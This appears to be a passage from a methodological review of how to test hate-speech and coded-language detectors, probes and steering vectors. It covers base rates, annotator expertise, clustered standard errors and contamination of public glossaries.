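*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of hate detection by date, covering 20 models and Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models' F1 fell for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. The researchers give the example of mT0-large, an open multilingual model, whose F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. They suggest that models rely on old associations and miss new ones.

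A simpler explanation for the scores is that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. These shares can be calculated from the harmless-class F1 of one model, which labelled every post harmless. When hate gets rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so its F1 for hateful posts falls even if it behaves exactly as before. mT0-large's scores imply that it caught about 49% of hateful posts and flagged about 44% of harmless ones in both years, so its detection had not got worse. A test by date should therefore report recall and the false positive rate for each period.

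A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem. It compares 341 sentences with copies in which a recent word replaces an older one of the same meaning, so any change in the verdict must come from the word. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective API on 2.9%. Most of the new words, such as "doomscrolling", were not hateful codes, but a tester could use the same method to swap an old code for its replacement. The tester would also need to measure recall, because a control that passes every sentence would have no changed verdicts.

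Di Bonaventura and colleagues also checked whether models that rank high on HateCheck rank high on the yearly test. The correlation was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.59 to 0.13. This gives no reason to use HateCheck in place of a test on recent posts, though the interval is too wide to show that HateCheck's best models do worse over time.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A probe may miss coded posts because the model hasn't learned the code, because the hidden state lacks the covert meaning, or because the probe's direction doesn't cover that meaning. Testers can distinguish these causes with a few comparisons on the same posts, but not from recall alone.

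A text-only baseline shows how much harm can be detected from vocabulary alone. It should be trained on the same examples as the probe and tested on the same held-out terms. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only on familiar datasets, while Tsatsos also made it on new ones.

The tester should also have the language model classify each post, in a separate conversation so that the request doesn't change the hidden states the probe reads. The first prompt defines coded language in general without revealing what the coded term in the post means, and the second adds the covert meaning. If the model misclassifies the post with the first prompt but not the second, it probably hadn't learned the term's covert meaning.

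The remaining comparison is with a new probe, trained on coded and innocent uses of the same term and tested on other posts that contain it. This tests whether the two uses can be told apart from the model's hidden states. The probe's score doesn't predict how well a control would catch a new code, because an operator facing one wouldn't have the labelled examples this probe was trained on.

| Result | Most likely cause |
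|---|---|
| The model judges the posts correctly only after the prompt gives the covert meaning | The model hasn't learned the code |
| The model explains the code when asked, but the new probe does no better than the text-only baseline | The covert meaning is missing from the hidden states the probe reads |
| The model explains the code and the new probe beats the baseline, but the original probe doesn't | The original direction doesn't cover the covert meaning |
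| The original probe ranks coded uses above innocent ones but flags few of them | The threshold is too high |
| The original probe flags coded and innocent uses equally often | The probe responds to the term or its topic |

None of these diagnoses is certain. A model may refuse to explain a code it knows. The new probe may fail because it had too few examples, or because the covert meaning appears at a different layer or a later token, so the tester should try several layers and tokens before concluding that the meaning is absent. The new probe could also succeed where the model's answers fail, as Choo and colleagues' probes did. In that case, the probe may have learned from its labels a distinction that the model doesn't normally use.

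A steering vector can be tested against random directions of the same length. If they reduce harm as much as the steering vector does, the reduction comes from disturbing the model, not from anything the vector represents. Zhang and colleagues' harm-word direction passed this check, because random directions barely changed refusals. A harder check uses directions built in the same way as the steering vector, but from labels unrelated to harm. Tsatsos made 38 of these to judge how far a safety direction had rotated between models, and they would also suit steering because they reflect real differences between texts.

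A direction that reliably detects a code meets all three conditions for detection, even if adding or removing it doesn't change what the model writes.

### Scoring steered text

A scorer that misses coded hate can make steering look successful when it has only changed how the model expresses hate. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are openly hateful and the rest are harmless. The scorer catches 95% of open hate and 30% of coded hate, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. It will flag 19% + 4% = 23% of all replies. Now suppose steering turns every openly hateful reply into a coded one. The scorer will flag 6% + 4% = 10%, so measured harm falls by more than half even though just as many replies are hateful.

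People who know the codes need to label a sample of the replies without knowing which came from the steered model. The sample should include replies the scorer passed as well as those it flagged, since any codes it missed will be in the replies it passed. The tester can then calculate the scorer's recall and false positive rate separately for steered and unsteered text. A single agreement figure, such as the 92.6% for Liu and colleagues' judge in DogBench, doesn't show whether errors bias the comparison between the two.

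A scorer that works on people's posts may also do worse on a model's text. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate detectors on 7,838 texts from six language models and found that the detectors did worse on text from newer versions. A scorer that does well on one model's replies may therefore do worse after that model is upgraded.

Testers should also report how much steering damages the model's replies, alongside the harm scores. Perplexity can reveal incoherent text, but people should read some replies too, because dull repetition can have low perplexity. To measure how often the steered model fails to help with harmless requests, the tester counts refusals and useless replies. These requests should include harder tests than recipes, such as writing a guidebook entry on cosmopolitan Trieste and explaining what *Pravda* meant by "rootless cosmopolitans", because a vector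 aimed at the coded use of "cosmopolitan" could affect both.

### Annotators who don't know the code

The labels may be wrong. If none of the five annotators recognizes the dog whistle in a post, they will all label the post harmless, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. If a control then correctly flags it, the test will count that as a false alarm.

Hiring more people of the same kind doesn't help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that crowd workers without proper training tend to label by spotting keywords, which is the habit the test is meant to detect in a control. De Kock and colleagues instead hired doctoral researchers who specialise in the language of the two forums, and gave them ten example posts for each word. In a trial of 50 words per forum, their agreement with one of the paper's authors was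 0.76 and 0.79 (kappa). But a single expert then labelled each full list, so the final labels include any mistakes that person made. For Argentine Spanish, *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) used six hired annotators who were native speakers of the dialect and frequent users of social networks.

Even informed people disagree, both about what a post means and about whether that meaning is harmful. To separate the two, annotators can label each post twice, before and after reading a note on the term's covert meaning. If a label changes from harmless to harmful, the annotator needed to know the code to see the harm. This identifies coded posts more directly than searching for listed terms. Innocent uses of the term should come with the same note, or annotators may learn to treat the note as a hint that the post is harmful.

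The two questions also call for different instructions for annotators. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply written rules, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own views. Prescriptive labelling suits the question of whether a post uses "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish", because that question usually has a correct answer. Descriptive labelling is better for judging how harmful the post is, and the tester can record the share of annotators who call it harmful rather than just the majority vote.

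The choice of annotators affects that share. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that people have a mild tendency to see more hate in posts about their own group than others do. Chance and colleagues add that splitting annotators into insiders and outsiders hides disagreement among the insiders. Dropping all disputed posts avoids these problems but makes the test too easy. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a large sample of tweets and found that annotators had disagreed on a larger share of the hateful tweets the best classifiers missed than of hateful tweets overall.

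### From test scores to a platform

A test needs many coded posts to measure recall, so they make up a far larger share of the test than of a platform's posts. Suppose 500 of a platform's 100,000 posts are coded hate, and a control has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 300 coded posts and wrongly flags 4,975 of the other 99,500. Only 300 of its 5,275 flags are correct, a precision of 5.7%.

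The real figure would probably be lower than the assumed 0.5%. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022 and found that on average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Coded hate is only a part of that.

To reach a precision of 50% in the original example, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.3% without losing recall. Small tests can't measure a rate that low, because a control with that rate would flag none of 500 harmless posts about 22% of the time. The tester therefore needs one sample with many coded posts to measure recall and another of many thousands of random posts to measure false alarms. The random sample would contain too few hateful posts to measure recall well, since *HateDay*'s 20,000 Kenyan tweets included only 31 hateful ones.

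*HateDay* also shows how much a score can change with the share of hateful posts. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck and its translations but 9.4% on the random tweets, across the models and languages tested. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real performance, which is true of precision, the measure that reflects what a moderator experiences. But random scores would get about 69% on the English HateCheck, where 69% of sentences are hateful, and under 1% on the tweets. The models may therefore rank tweets much better than the two figures suggest.

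Part of the problem, however, is that models do confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each language or country, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. With public models, catching more than 80% of hate would require people to review at least a tenth of all tweets, which for English meant about 5.1 million a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hate in most places. These figures cover all hate, and a control for coded hate would probably need more human review to catch the same share.

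### How many independent tests there are

DogBench fills 50 templates with 223 terms to make 11,150 prompts, but prompts that share a term are not independent tests. If a model doesn't know a term, it will probably mishandle most of the 50 prompts that contain it. With more templates, a tester can better estimate how the model handles that term, but not how it handles other codes.

Psychologists have called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy since 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with two imaginary experimenters who compare people's performance on nouns and verbs. They use different sets of words and reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. Each result holds for the words chosen but not for nouns and verbs in general.

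Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors as a correction. With s for the score on one prompt, s̄ for the average, and n for the number of prompts, the formula is

SE² = (usual SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every pair of different prompts i and j that share a term, counted in both orders. If prompts with the same term tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On real tests, Miller found clustered errors 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as the usual ones. The choice of cluster depends on how the tester collected the data, as Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue. The 223 terms stand in for all the codes a control might meet, so terms are the natural cluster.

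Templates matter too if the result is supposed to apply to other wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both items and prompt wordings as random samples. With T terms and P templates, the error is then roughly

SE² ≈ σ² (a/T + b/P + c/(TP))

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, a is the share of it from differences between terms, b is the share from templates, and c is the rest. A harmful reply rate of 16.7%, close to DogBench's average, makes σ² about 0.139. If all 11,150 prompts were independent, the standard error would be 0.35 percentage points. If terms account for 20% of the variance and templates for 10%, the standard error is 2.0 points, nearly six times as large. With only 36 terms, the number DogBench's published percentages suggest, it would be 3.3 points.

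In the example with 223 terms, the formula also shows that doubling the number of terms lowers the error from 2.0 points to 1.9, while doubling the number of templates lowers it to 1.6. A tester who wrote only a handful of templates might therefore reduce the error more by writing more templates than by looking for more coded terms.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty in recall by resampling instead of using formulas. A program draws terms at random with replacement, keeps all the posts for each term it draws, recalculates recall, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* for a well-known test of mathematical reasoning, which has 50 variants of each of 100 school questions. Earlier researchers had reported that models consistently did worse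 on the variants than on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues resampled whole questions, only 8 of 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the 8 remaining results. Held-out codes could similarly be rarer words or longer phrases than familiar ones, and recall may then drop for that reason rather than because the codes are new to the control.

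When comparing two controls on a small test, the tester should calculate the difference between them for each term and then the uncertainty of the average difference, because both controls will tend to do badly on the same terms. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with few clusters, and recommends a Bayesian model that allows for clustering. With ten held-out terms, the tester can also easily report the recall for each one, which shows whether a control with an average of 50% catches half the harmful uses of every term or all the harmful uses of five terms and none of the others.

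### Codes that models have read about

The Mendelsohn glossary has been public since 2023, with explanations and real examples. The training data of any language model trained since then may include it, along with HateCheck's sentences, which are also online. That would help a control built on such a model catch the listed codes when they appear on a platform, but the control's score on the glossary would overstate how well it handles codes that nobody has written about.

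A tester can check for contamination by comparing listed terms with unlisted ones of similar age and frequency, or by testing whether the model can complete a glossary entry word for word. Neither check is conclusive, since a famous code will also appear in news articles and a model can have learned an entry without being able to reproduce it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared results over time and found no sign of contamination in their test of new words. Codes that arose after the model's training data ended are the safest choice, though some of them will be too old to use with each new model.

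That is a reason to keep part of a test private and to replace it regularly. De Kock and colleagues give their posts and lists of terms only to verified researchers. Privacy also keeps users of a code from learning that moderators have noticed it. But outsiders can't check the labels in a private test, and several errors in published tests of coded language were found only because the terms, prompts or detailed scores were public. A private test can also leak, because sending its posts to a model hosted by a company gives the company a copy.

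A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the labelling rules and the older terms, and to withhold recent terms until they are so widely known that secrecy no longer matters. If testers replace terms each year, a lower score could mean that the control is worse or that the new codes are harder. Testers can tell which by keeping some private terms the same each year.
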